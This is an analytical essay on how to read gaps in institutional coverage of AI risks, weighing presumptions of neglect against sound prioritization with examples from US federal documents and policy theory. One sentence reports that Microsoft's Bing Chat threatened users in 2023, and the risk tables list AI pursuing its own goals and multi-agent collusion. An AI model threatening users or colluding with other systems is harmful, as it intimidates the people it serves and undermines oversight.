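# Neglected or Rightly Deprioritized: How to Read Gaps in the Coverage of AI Risks

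## What a coverage gap shows and what it leaves undecided

A gap analysis of AI risk compares a list of risks with a set of institutional documents, such as laws, agency rules or company safety policies, and reports which risks the documents rarely address. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 risks with 684 US federal documents on AI. The documents are statutes, bills, regulations, executive orders and agency papers from January 2020 to January 2026. Of these, 332 mention security vulnerabilities in AI systems. Nine mention multi-agent risks, the harms that can arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or setting off one another's failures. None mentions AI welfare, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient.

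The count alone does not show whether the less-covered risks have been overlooked or matter less, partly because of how the researchers produced the count.

### How researchers produce the count

The 24 risks come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which extracted 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. Slattery and colleagues aimed to be comprehensive and could not also capture how likely or severe each risk is. Environmental harm and the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons each get one row. The list also includes risks that few earlier frameworks mention. AI welfare appears in only 3% of the 74 frameworks and multi-agent risks in 7%, and these are also the two risks with the least coverage in the federal count.

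The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University maintains. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive includes laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that address AI directly and substantively, whether enacted or only proposed. It deliberately excludes laws of general application, so it would include a regulation applying the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to discriminatory AI but not the Act itself. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, add that the archive does not cover unwritten practice.

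The total also depends on what counts as one document. Screeners divide large statutes into sections and enter each section on AI separately. Their standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly US defense law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* traces a large portion of the AI law enacted from January 2020 to March 2025 to these acts. A single defense act can therefore add several documents to the total, and Hung and colleagues give a narrow provision the same weight as a major executive order. Many texts in the archive have no legal force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the mapping, found that 43% of the "hard law" documents in the whole archive are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are still proposals.

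Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, then scored each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A 1 means the text does not mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3 requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The researchers chose this model after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

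Hung and colleagues use the scores to compute two measures of *coverage*, the extent to which the documents address a risk. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention the risk. Among the documents that mention it, depth is the share that score a 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it (breadth) | Documents that score 3 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities | 332 (48.5%) | 73 | 22.0% |
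| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 | 27.2% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (23.8%) | 72 | 44.2% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 (5.6%) | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (5.6%) | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (5.6%) | 2 | 5.3% |
| Power centralization | 21 (3.1%) | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2.3%) | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1.3%) | 1 | 11.1% |
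| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | none |

Breadth and depth are both useful because risks with equal breadth can differ in depth. Three risks have 38 mentions each, yet 17 documents set out detailed measures against toxic content and only two do so for environmental harm. Depth doesn't mean much for risks at the bottom of the table, where one more detailed document on multi-agent risks, for example, would raise their depth from 11% to 20%.

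The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the scoring model tends to over-attribute coverage when a text contains governance-related language, and advises readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. Such errors inflate counts, so the zeros and near-zeros are probably more reliable than the high numbers. The least reliable count is for "governance failure", the risk that oversight does not keep up with AI. The model scored 267 documents as mentioning it, which would make it the second most covered risk. An earlier version of the initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautioned readers not to rely on that high rank because the model did not understand the category well enough. The initiative's project page still describes the findings as indicative, with a systematic validation study under way.

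### Four terms

A *coverage gap* is a risk that gets little or no coverage in the documents examined. There is good evidence that multi-agent risks and AI welfare are coverage gaps in US federal AI documents. The term leaves open whether anyone has made a mistake.

*Neglectedness* means how few resources a problem now receives. It is one of three criteria, along with importance and tractability, in a method for comparing problems, and like "coverage gap" it doesn't imply failure. Coverage is at best a partial sign of neglectedness, because federal texts are only one form of effort. Laboratories could be spending heavily on the safety of interacting AI systems while Congress writes nothing about it, and Hung and colleagues note that some risks call for technical management more than for legislation. A risk can also appear in hundreds of bills but have no staff or money assigned to it.

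*Genuine neglect* implies a failure, because the risk receives less effort than it merits, given its severity, what people could do about it and what already protects against it. *Justified deprioritization* means that a risk receives little dedicated effort and good reasons support that allocation, even if nobody has worked through them.

To get from a coverage gap to either of these last two judgments, an analyst needs to know how bad the risk is, how far effort would reduce it and what protection is already in place. The inputs lack the first and third of these, because the risk catalogue leaves out severity and AGORA leaves out general law. The scores don't show whether a measure would work, since a 3 means only that a text describes the measure in detail.

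### Six explanations and two questions

Several different histories could lie behind the same empty row.

- The risk may be minor. Severity here means the harm a risk would do, weighted by its probability, and a legislature that gave all 24 risks equal space would be misusing its time.
- More effort might not help much. Tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Hung and colleagues offer a version of this explanation for multi-agent risks, where the accountability of AI agents for harm remains underdeveloped and policymakers face great uncertainty. For power centralization, inequality and similar risks they point to disputes over values and distribution that make consensus hard to reach. That second difficulty is political, and it may say little about whether a policy would work once adopted.
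- A general mechanism may already apply, meaning a law, regulator or safeguard not written for AI that nonetheless reaches the risk. AGORA's scope makes all such protection invisible, which matters for a heavily regulated sector like finance.
- Action may not be due yet. Where a sector has been slow to adopt AI, the immediate need for rules is lower. Waiting has a price, though: Hung and colleagues found enacted texts that took up to 664 days to get from proposal to enactment.
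- Officials may have weighed the risk and left it out for a bad reason, such as a faulty estimate of its severity or pressure from a firm that would have borne the cost of a rule.
- Nobody may have thought about it.

These explanations can overlap because they do not all answer the same question. Severity, tractability, existing protection and timing are facts about the risk and its surroundings that bear on whether the omission was *warranted*, even if nobody in government noticed them. Whether officials *considered* the risk is a separate question about institutional history. The omission may be warranted or unwarranted, and officials may or may not have considered the risk, which gives four cases.

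| | The omission was warranted | The omission was unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials considered the risk** | They judged it minor, hard to reduce, already handled or not yet due, and they were right | They left it out on a wrong estimate or for a bad motive |
| **Officials did not consider the risk** | Nobody looked, but the risk is minor or something else already contains it | Nobody looked, and the risk is serious, reducible and without adequate protection |

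Justified deprioritization fills the left column and genuine neglect the right. In everyday speech, "neglect" usually suggests inattention, which would put it in the bottom row instead. Suppose a Senate committee hears testimony on multi-agent risks, concludes that AI agents will not trade with one another at scale for a decade, and drops a clause on the subject. If the agents are doing so within a year, the omission was a mistake even though the committee deliberated. Now suppose that no drafter thinks of some new way to defraud people with AI, but the fraud statutes apply whatever tool the fraudster uses. The omission then does little harm, even though nobody decided on it.

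AI welfare, which received no coverage, could belong in any of the four cells. Officials may have asked whether present systems can suffer and reasonably concluded that they cannot. They may have dropped the subject because it sounded absurd, even though the systems had interests that deserved protection. Or they may never have considered the question, which could be harmless or serious depending on facts about the systems. Slattery and colleagues lean towards concern and think the topic deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. Their reason is uncertainty about the systems themselves, so a count of federal documents neither strengthens nor weakens their case.

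The corpus also contains little evidence of deliberation. AGORA collects instruments, and its screeners exclude texts that mention AI only in passing or in non-operative language such as a bill's "findings of Congress". If an agency studies a risk and decides not to write a rule, there is ordinarily nothing for AGORA to collect. If an explicit decision not to address a risk did enter the archive, it would score a 2 for mentioning the risk and count as coverage. Deliberate omissions and oversights therefore tend to look the same in the data.

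### What the mapping's authors conclude from it

Hung and colleagues mostly limit their claims to what their data support. They describe their measure as one of documentary attention and state that thin coverage does not necessarily mean inadequate governance, since general law, sector regulation, state measures or private standards may supply the protection. Extensive coverage likewise does not guarantee effective governance. They offer the mapping as a diagnostic tool for choosing what to investigate next. In their discussion, brevity may reflect a deliberate preference for flexible rules, or it may be what they call symbolic governance, in which a text acknowledges a risk without creating anything enforceable. They concede that length and specificity cannot establish which. When they suggest that some sectors get less attention than they should, they rely on a separate survey of 272 experts.

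Other texts from the same circle show how easily a count of coverage can be read as a judgment about priorities. The earlier version of the *AI Governance Map* took the emphasis on model safety to suggest that legislators were willing to devote attention and resources to it "rather than focusing on human centered risks", though it added that the sparsely covered rows might only reflect a general lack of attention to those topics. The initiative's current dashboard lists the same five risks as most covered and the same five as least covered, but it suggests that the pattern may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, or how directly it maps onto established regulatory concepts. The ranking fits both explanations equally well, although only the first attributes priorities to legislators.

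The word "neglected" implies that a risk deserved more coverage than it got. CSET describes the aim of the mapping as finding which risks governance strategies have "addressed or neglected", and Arnold and colleagues use the same pair of words in their list of research questions for AGORA. In both cases, the data can show only that a risk is rarely covered. Neil Thompson, one of the repository's authors, said in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that a lopsided focus is a shortcoming if the overlooked risks are "of similar importance". Judging whether they are requires evidence beyond the coverage counts.

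Analysts disagree about what to infer from a coverage gap while that evidence is thin. Some presume that an uncovered risk is neglected. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an online essay that found enforceable provisions in only 2% of the cells of its own policy grid, leans toward this view by treating weak enforcement as the binding constraint. Others presume that institutions have set sound priorities until someone shows otherwise. A third group weighs a risk's importance, tractability and neglectedness together. A fourth directly estimates marginal value, meaning the good that one more unit of effort would do given the effort already made.

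## The case for presuming that an uncovered risk is neglected

The case for presuming neglect is that legislators, agencies and companies mostly write about risks they already have tools for and avoid risks whose remedies would burden them. If that's right, an empty row in a gap analysis mainly reflects what these institutions were able or willing to do, and is weak evidence of whether the risk deserved attention. Anyone who wants to leave the risk uncovered should therefore have to give a reason.

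A lack of coverage is evidence that a risk is minor only if institutions ignore minor risks more often than serious ones. Suppose they ignore 90% of minor risks and 30% of serious ones. A lack of coverage then triples the odds that a risk is minor. If they ignore 80% of minor risks and 75% of serious ones, the odds rise by only about 7%, so the analyst learns almost nothing. People who presume neglect think real institutions are close to the second case.

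But an analyst who has learned nothing from the lack of coverage still has her original estimate, which may be that the risk is small. To presume that the risk is neglected, she needs a separate argument about the burden of proof.

### What 21 instruments cover

Covi Franklin's *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, published in April 2026, provides the most direct support for the claim about institutions. Franklin scored 21 instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several companies' safety policies, on 29 risk subcategories. A 0 means that the text does not mention the risk, a 1 that it mentions the risk without operative provisions, a 2 that it has specific provisions, and a 3 that those provisions are backed by enforcement, such as audits or penalties. The mean of the 609 scores is 0.64. When Franklin grouped the subcategories into eight categories, 58% of the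 scores were 0, 30% were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3.

The widest contrasts appear in the companies' own frameworks, here Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Category | Average of all 21 instruments | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
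| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Both companies outscore the EU AI Act, which gets 1.3 on alignment and 0.5 on security. Franklin argues that AI companies already run safety evaluations and publish documentation about their models, so rules about these are easy to write. A response to job losses would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, and nobody has set up a way to coordinate them. Franklin concludes that governance "follows institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude".

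The pattern is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the matrix doesn't record how large each risk is. The scores would look the same if loss of control over AI really were a graver danger than unemployment and the drafters had recognized this.

Franklin also offers self-interest as an explanation, saying that companies address risks when solving them lets the companies keep deploying models, and ignore risks they contribute to. The table supports this less than it first seems to. Anthropic's economic score equals the average for all 21 instruments, and both companies are within 0.05 of the average on human and societal risks. Governments and international bodies, which don't sell AI models, covered those risks about as little. Both companies score above the average on governance and institutional risks, a category that includes regulatory capture and the concentration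 of power in a few labs, though a category score could still hide a zero on lab concentration itself. The companies differ from the others in how much they write about technical safety, and the capability explanation accounts for that at least as well as self-interest does.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Franklin reports that no corporate instrument scores a 3 on any subcategory, but scores of 2 or lower cannot average 2.3. The essay also gives 2.3 as the highest score in the matrix, yet reports that 2% of category-level cells score 3. It doesn't explain how subcategory scores are combined into category scores. The contrast between technical and economic risks is large enough that a moderate error would not erase it. The 2% is only three or four cells out of 168, so it is weak evidence.

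The ranking also depends on the sample. Franklin chose instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which would raise alignment's rank. In the broader collection that the MIT AI Risk Initiative mapped, risks specific to frontier AI tend to be underrepresented, as do societal risks. The bottom of the ranking is better supported, since the devaluation of human effort is also among the least covered risks in the federal count.

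### How an issue stays off the agenda

Political scientists were debating institutional silence long before AI policy existed. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised colleagues who looked for power only where decisions were being made. They argued that power can also keep an issue from ever coming up for a decision. They called this *nondecision-making*, the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures.

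Bachrach and Baratz took an example from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town, Springdale. School administrators there had basic grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that most leaders were not professionals. No one rejected the grievances, so a researcher who went through the town's decisions would have found no sign of them. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from deciding not to act, since the existing bias stops the question from coming up at all.

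If the same thing happens in AI policy, a corpus of bills and rules will underrepresent the risks that powerful groups would rather not discuss. But the theory also requires evidence that a count of documents doesn't provide. Bachrach and Baratz expected the objection that a nondecision is a nonevent and so can't be observed. They replied that a researcher can observe the latent issue and the bias that suppresses it. For job losses from AI, that might mean finding a union that wanted a reporting rule and the procedure or expectation that led it not to ask for one. They also warned that there is "no shortcut" to understanding how decisions come about, and that warning applies to scoring texts from 0 to 3.

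Critics doubted that anyone could observe nondecisions. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that no scholar, including the two who introduced the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on it. He blamed the concept itself, which he thought rested on unrealistic assumptions and required data that are hard or impossible to get. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept fails to separate covert control from a more general bias in the system.

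Debnam's complaint also applies to the presumption of neglect, which treats "what institutions can already do" and "what suits them" as one cause. A company that quietly talks a senator out of a clause on market concentration is exercising covert control. A standards body full of engineers may write ten pages on model testing and none on wages without anyone intending to suppress the subject. Either would make a lack of coverage a poor guide to whether a risk deserves attention. The standards body's omission is much easier to document, though, and doesn't require proof of a motive.

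### Research that nobody funds

A gap can also persist because nobody produces the knowledge that would justify closing it. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines undone science as research that social movements and other civil society groups consider broadly beneficial but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. The paper argues that research tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups because it is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders. It calls this "only a tendency", since funders differ, elites disagree with one another, scientists have some autonomy, and some projects need no outside money.

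One of their cases shows how a technical standard can keep a question from being addressed. People living beside refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana suspected that emissions were making them ill. With activists' help, they collected air over a few minutes in cheap samplers called buckets, typically during flaring or after an accident. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators sample for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits are averages over eight hours or a year. Activists announced that one bucket sample from New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Experts rejected such comparisons because the limit applies only to averages. They were right about the standard, but it did not address the residents' question, which was what short peaks do to health. Even the monitoring programme that Shell began in the town of Norco,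 after residents' samples had shown high concentrations there, was designed around long-term averages.

Other cases in the same article make it harder to assume that undone research is worth doing. Among British breast cancer advocates, only a marginalised minority sees environmental causes as undone science, while most support the genetic research that the charities already fund. American alcohol researchers told interviewers that public hostility deterred them from trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, so pressure from outside science can also leave research undone. Frickel and colleagues also acknowledge that campaigners sometimes want less research on a subject. Calling research undone identifies a dispute about priorities but doesn't settle who is right.

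*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to undone science in AI. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities for high-stakes topics in deployed systems, such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. With credit for joint papers divided, these topics made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The researchers put much of the blame on commercial incentives, but if those were the main cause, the universities' share should be much higher. They also say that only the companies have the interaction logs and incident reports such research needs, which would hold back universities in particular.

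The mix of topics fits the incentive explanation better than the total does. Hallucinations and coding errors, which make a product worse, account for about 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Misinformation accounts for roughly 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. But that company figure represents only eight papers, and companies and universities are about level on persuasion and other behavioural risks, where a company might have the most to hide.

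Gaps like these may perpetuate themselves. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) predicts that once large AI infrastructure dominates science, questions outside its agenda will become harder to pursue, even if nobody prohibits them, because work on them will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. In policy, a risk that gets little coverage would attract little research, and the resulting lack of evidence would keep its coverage low.

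### Who should have to prove what

That loop is the best reason for shifting the burden of proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring very strong evidence before regulating leads to the systematic neglect of some risks, because the available evidence is lopsided. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Effects on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and there is no data on kinds of accidents that haven't happened yet. A legislature that waits for proof will tend to act on the risks that are easiest to measure.

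Frickel and colleagues also describe a dispute over chlorine that shows how much can depend on who bears the burden of proof. US and Canadian regulators restrict industrial chemicals one at a time, once someone has shown that a particular substance is harmful. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, wanted governments to presume that the whole class of chlorinated chemicals was dangerous and make industry show which ones were both essential and safe. There are tens of thousands of these substances and by-products, perhaps hundreds of thousands. That is too many to test, so under the existing rule most of them stay on the market by default. The proposal failed, and thousands of little-studied chlorinated chemicals remained unregulated.

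But reversing the burden of proof creates the same problem for the other side. The AI Risk Repository is so long that no legislature could justify every omission, and critics could add entries faster than officials could answer them. The chlorine campaigners had an answer to this, because chemicals from the same class, such as DDT and PCBs, had already proved harmful, whereas the only reason to worry about an uncovered AI risk may be that somebody once listed it. To be workable, the burden of proof would have to shift only when there is some independent reason to suspect serious harm. That reason would then provide most of the case for presuming neglect, and the gap in coverage would add little.

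Casper and colleagues offer a better way to divide the burden, based on what the regulation would do. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models or report incidents. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which helps produce the missing evidence and usually has much smaller downsides if the worry turns out to be unfounded.

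### From the lowest scores to the highest return

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* tells policymakers that the three lowest-scoring categories (economic, societal and operational risks) represent "the highest marginal return on new governance investment". That conclusion depends on at least four premises.

- *Little effort is going into these risks from any source.* The scores are partial evidence for this. They leave out budgets, staff and general law, although Franklin concedes that outcomes will depend partly on how far such law can stretch.
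- *The harm at stake is large compared with that from better-covered risks.* The matrix contains nothing on this.
- *New governance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost.* The matrix contains nothing on this either. Franklin notes that even a 3 reflects a text's intent and not its efficacy.
- *Returns diminish*, so that the first rule on a bare subject does more good than the fifth on a crowded one. Scores from a single date can't show this.

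So the scores supply part of the first premise and none of the others. An invented example shows why the others matter. Suppose a well-covered risk threatens 100 units of harm and one more rule would remove 5% of it, while an uncovered risk threatens 20 units and a first rule would remove 10%. The rule for the covered risk would prevent 5 units of harm and the rule for the uncovered risk would prevent 2, even though the uncovered risk has the lower score and its rule would remove a larger share of the harm.

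Franklin's own findings also count against the conclusion. Franklin argues that the lowest-scoring categories need entirely new forms of governance and institutions that don't yet exist. If so, early spending might achieve very little until someone builds those institutions. Franklin also calls enforcement the binding constraint on AI governance as a whole. In that case, the best investment could be inspectors for risks that already score a 2, where provisions exist but compliance is effectively optional. Economic risks may still offer the highest return, but showing that would take other evidence.

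A defender of the presumption can accept all this and reply that it was only meant to put inquiries in order. An analyst would use a gap to decide where to look first and whom to ask for an explanation, and would leave priorities open until the answers came in. This position is much more defensible, and some of Franklin's proposals fit it well. A duty to report AI-driven workforce changes above a threshold would be a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense. It would help show how large the harm is, which is the second premise, and a government could adopt it without first taking a view on marginal returns.

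The reply concedes a good deal. Inquiries take time too, and an analyst who worked through a catalogue from the emptiest row up could spend months on trivial risks before reaching a serious one with a single weak provision. She also couldn't report "neglected" as a finding, since on this reading the word only marks a question she hasn't yet investigated. The thin federal coverage of multi-agent risks would justify asking an agency whether it has studied the subject, but not telling Congress that it should have legislated.

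## The case for presuming that institutions have set sound priorities

The opposite presumption is that when a legislature or agency has written little about a risk, its staff had better uses for their time, and critics must show otherwise. This could be true even if no official ever ranked the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, because budgets, complaints and lawsuits can push officials towards a sensible allocation of their time.

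The view draws on four arguments of principle: effort is finite, rules about AI can duplicate rules about harms, general defences protect against many risks at once, and waiting is sometimes better than acting now.

### Ten officers and five risks

Suppose a regulator has ten officers and faces five risks, which would do 100, 60, 10, 10 and 5 units of harm a year if nobody dealt with them. Each officer assigned to a risk prevents a tenth of its remaining harm. The first officer on the largest risk therefore prevents 10 units, the second 9 and the third 8.1.

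| Policy | Officers on each risk, from largest to smallest | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 35.2 |
| At least one officer per risk | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 55.4 |
| No minimum | 7, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 68.4 |

The regulator that ignores three of the five risks prevents almost twice as much harm as the one that covers them all equally. Assigning even a token officer to every risk means preventing 13 fewer units of harm a year. Legislative time and the compliance departments of hospitals and banks are also limited, so a similar calculation applies to them. Hung and colleagues accept the general point, and ask readers not to treat the gaps they found as "a uniform call for more coverage".

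US administrative law offers some support for this reasoning. Sunstein and Vermeule (2014), in *The Law of "Not Now"*, observe that agencies frequently defer decisions and that limited resources require them to set priorities, often on their own assessment of what matters most. The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"* describes two Supreme Court cases that are in tension. *Heckler v. Chaney* made an agency's choice not to pursue an enforcement action presumptively unreviewable. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) seems to require an agency that is deciding whether to decide to consider only factors relevant to the decision itself, which would rule out workload and politics. The dispute is over who gets to choose, so a court that declines to second-guess an agency hasn't found that the agency chose well.

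The staffing example assumes that the regulator knows the numbers, but a regulator can get them wrong. If one of the 10-unit risks would really do 100 units of harm, the best plan puts five officers on each of the two largest risks and prevents 81.9 units. The regulator's mistake then allows 13.5 units of harm a year that the best plan would have prevented, about as much as assigning the token officers would have allowed. Scarcity forces even a well-informed regulator to leave gaps, but a badly informed or captured one will leave them too, so an analyst can't tell from the gaps alone which kind of regulator she is looking at.

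A shortage of staff also explains some gaps better than others. Detailed measures take time to draft and later require inspectors, while a brief mention takes only a few sentences. The shortage is therefore a good explanation when many documents mention a risk but few deal with it in detail. It's a weaker explanation for multi-agent risks, which hardly any of the documents mention.

### The law of the horse

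An older argument holds that rules should not be organized around a technology. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the US appeals judge Easterbrook (1996) compared internet law to a law school course on horses. Courts hear cases about horse sales, horse kicks, racing licences and veterinary care. A student who read them all would miss the principles of contract and tort that connect them, and would understand even the horse cases less well than someone who had studied the general rules. Easterbrook advised developing sound intellectual property law first and then applying it to computer networks. He thought lawyers' predictions about technology, including his own, were mostly wrong, and wanted initial rules that would be easy to reverse.

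A statute on AI fraud would invite the same objection. A criminal who clones a voice to empty someone's bank account commits the same wrong as one who hires an impressionist. The new statute would have to define AI, defendants would contest the definition, and courts would have two overlapping offences for one kind of harm. On this view, an empty row in a catalogue of AI risks may just mean that lawmakers have avoided duplicating existing law. Hung and colleagues suggest that drafters may be trying to avoid such regulatory overlap.

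Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that general law often relies on facts about the physical world that it doesn't state. A shopkeeper who may not sell pornography to children can usually see who is a child. A website receives identical requests from children and adults, so the same prohibition achieves much less online, even though its wording still applies. Lessig lists four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and *architecture*, meaning the features of a place that make some acts easy and others hard. In software, the code is the architecture. When code removes a constraint, lawmakers may have to add one. Email made bulk advertising nearly free, with a list of ten million addresses selling for $100, and Lessig thought a law requiring labels on spam could make such advertising expensive again.

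Easterbrook had already considered that cheaper copying might tempt more people to break the law. He wrote that this could justify more prosecutors but didn't call for different law. The two positions are therefore closer than the titles suggest. If AI only makes an existing wrong easier to commit, Easterbrook's answer may be enough. If it removes information that the law depends on, as the web did by hiding customers' ages, more prosecutors won't help. Voice cloning might do both, since it makes impersonation easier and takes away an easy way of checking who is on the telephone.

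Two parts of Easterbrook's case limit how far it supports the presumption. First, he thought the general rules needed repair, and complained that courts still couldn't say when a researcher may photocopy an article. Second, he advised lawmakers who don't know what is best to do "by and large, nothing" and let people make their own arrangements. Authors and readers can do that, but a person who catches an engineered disease, or whose savings vanish when two trading systems set each other off, never had anyone to bargain with. It's also hard to name the general law that would cover AI welfare. Judging how well existing law covers the other risks requires evidence beyond Easterbrook's argument.

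### Defences that work against many risks

Some protection isn't aimed at any particular risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose making resilience the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. Resilience is a society's capacity to deal with harm, and it includes steps taken in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail.

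Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups. They expect three of them to help however AI develops:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and equitable labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for instance through research on risks and technical expertise in government;
- setting up direct defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

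The remaining group includes open model releases and competition between regulators. They concede that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest case is bioterrorism, where restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment obstruct attackers whether they got their instructions from a chatbot or found them online. They therefore think it would be counterproductive to relabel existing dangers as AI risks and put AI-specific measures first. A follow-up essay from May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds an example from computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and have been freely available to attackers. But defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and they made the tools a core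 part of their defence. The essay acknowledges that the early years of internet attacks were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended.

Because AGORA leaves out general law, a government could reduce the danger from AI-assisted bioterrorism by passing a strict law on the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and its coverage score would not change. The law would also provide some protection against dangers that no catalogue lists yet.

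The argument doesn't depend on AI progressing slowly, either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and still want resilience to be central. But they also call it "the most neglected component today" and say institutions need serious reforms. The May essay calls the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan think decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have made the federal government bad at all three.

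So the people who make the strongest argument for general defences deny that governments have built them. Their work shows how a government could justify having no rules specific to a risk. To show that this justification applies to a particular government, an analyst would have to find actual defences, such as a DNA screening law or a hospital security budget. The justification is even weaker for power centralization, because Narayanan and Kapoor count preventing the concentration of power as part of resilience. If no other measures address that risk, the government's resilience is incomplete too.

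### When waiting pays

Legislators may also leave a risk alone because they expect to know more soon. The value of keeping their choices open is called *quasi-option value*. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has value. An ordinary one-time estimate of expected costs and benefits leaves this value out.

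An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares acting now with waiting in climate policy, and its cost function adapts easily to a rule on AI. Let μ be the strictness of the rule, from 0 to 1, and let S be the severity of the risk, which nobody knows yet. The total cost is

θμ² + αS(1 − μ).

The first term is the burden of the rule, which rises steeply as the rule gets stricter, and the second is the harm the rule fails to prevent. A legislature that acts now has to choose μ from its average estimate of S. If it waits, it can fit μ to what it learns, which lowers the expected sum of the two terms by α²V/(4θ), where V is the variance of the estimates it might hold after learning. Waiting is therefore more useful when the new information is likely to change the legislature's estimate substantially.

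With θ = 50, α = 1, and S equally likely to be 20 or 80, the best immediate choice is μ = 0.5, with an expected loss of 37.5. A legislature that learns S first will choose μ = 0.2 or 0.8, with an expected loss of 33. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by 4.5 units, and is worthwhile only if the delay does less than 4.5 units of additional harm. If no informative research is under way, V is zero and waiting has no benefit. The benefit also disappears if the legislature can amend the rule freely, because it could then start at 0.5 and adjust once the evidence came in.

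In climate policy, waiting to act can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action, and a large enough penalty for irreversible damage outweighs the value of waiting.

Legislators who delay a rule usually let companies keep deploying the technology, and deployment may be harder to undo than a rule. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Firms that don't bear all the damage they cause won't adopt it at the right pace on their own, so in this model the need for gradual adoption is a reason to regulate. The result would be weaker where people discover harms mainly by using the technology, because slower adoption would also slow learning.

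Waiting also differs from doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, contrasts pure waiting, which keeps a firm flexible but builds no capability, with a small pilot, which lets the firm learn before it commits. It also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a postponed decision counts as an option only if the downside is bounded and there is a real decision to make later. A legislature that has asked nobody to return to the subject does not meet those conditions.

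The regulator with ten officers could run its own pilot by moving one officer for a year from the 60-unit risk to a neglected 10-unit risk, which would sacrifice about 3.9 units. If the officer discovered that the neglected risk was ten times larger than estimated, the regulator could reassign its staff and gain 13.5 units in every later year. Over ten years, the expected gain would make up for the initial loss even if the chance of such a discovery were only about 3%.

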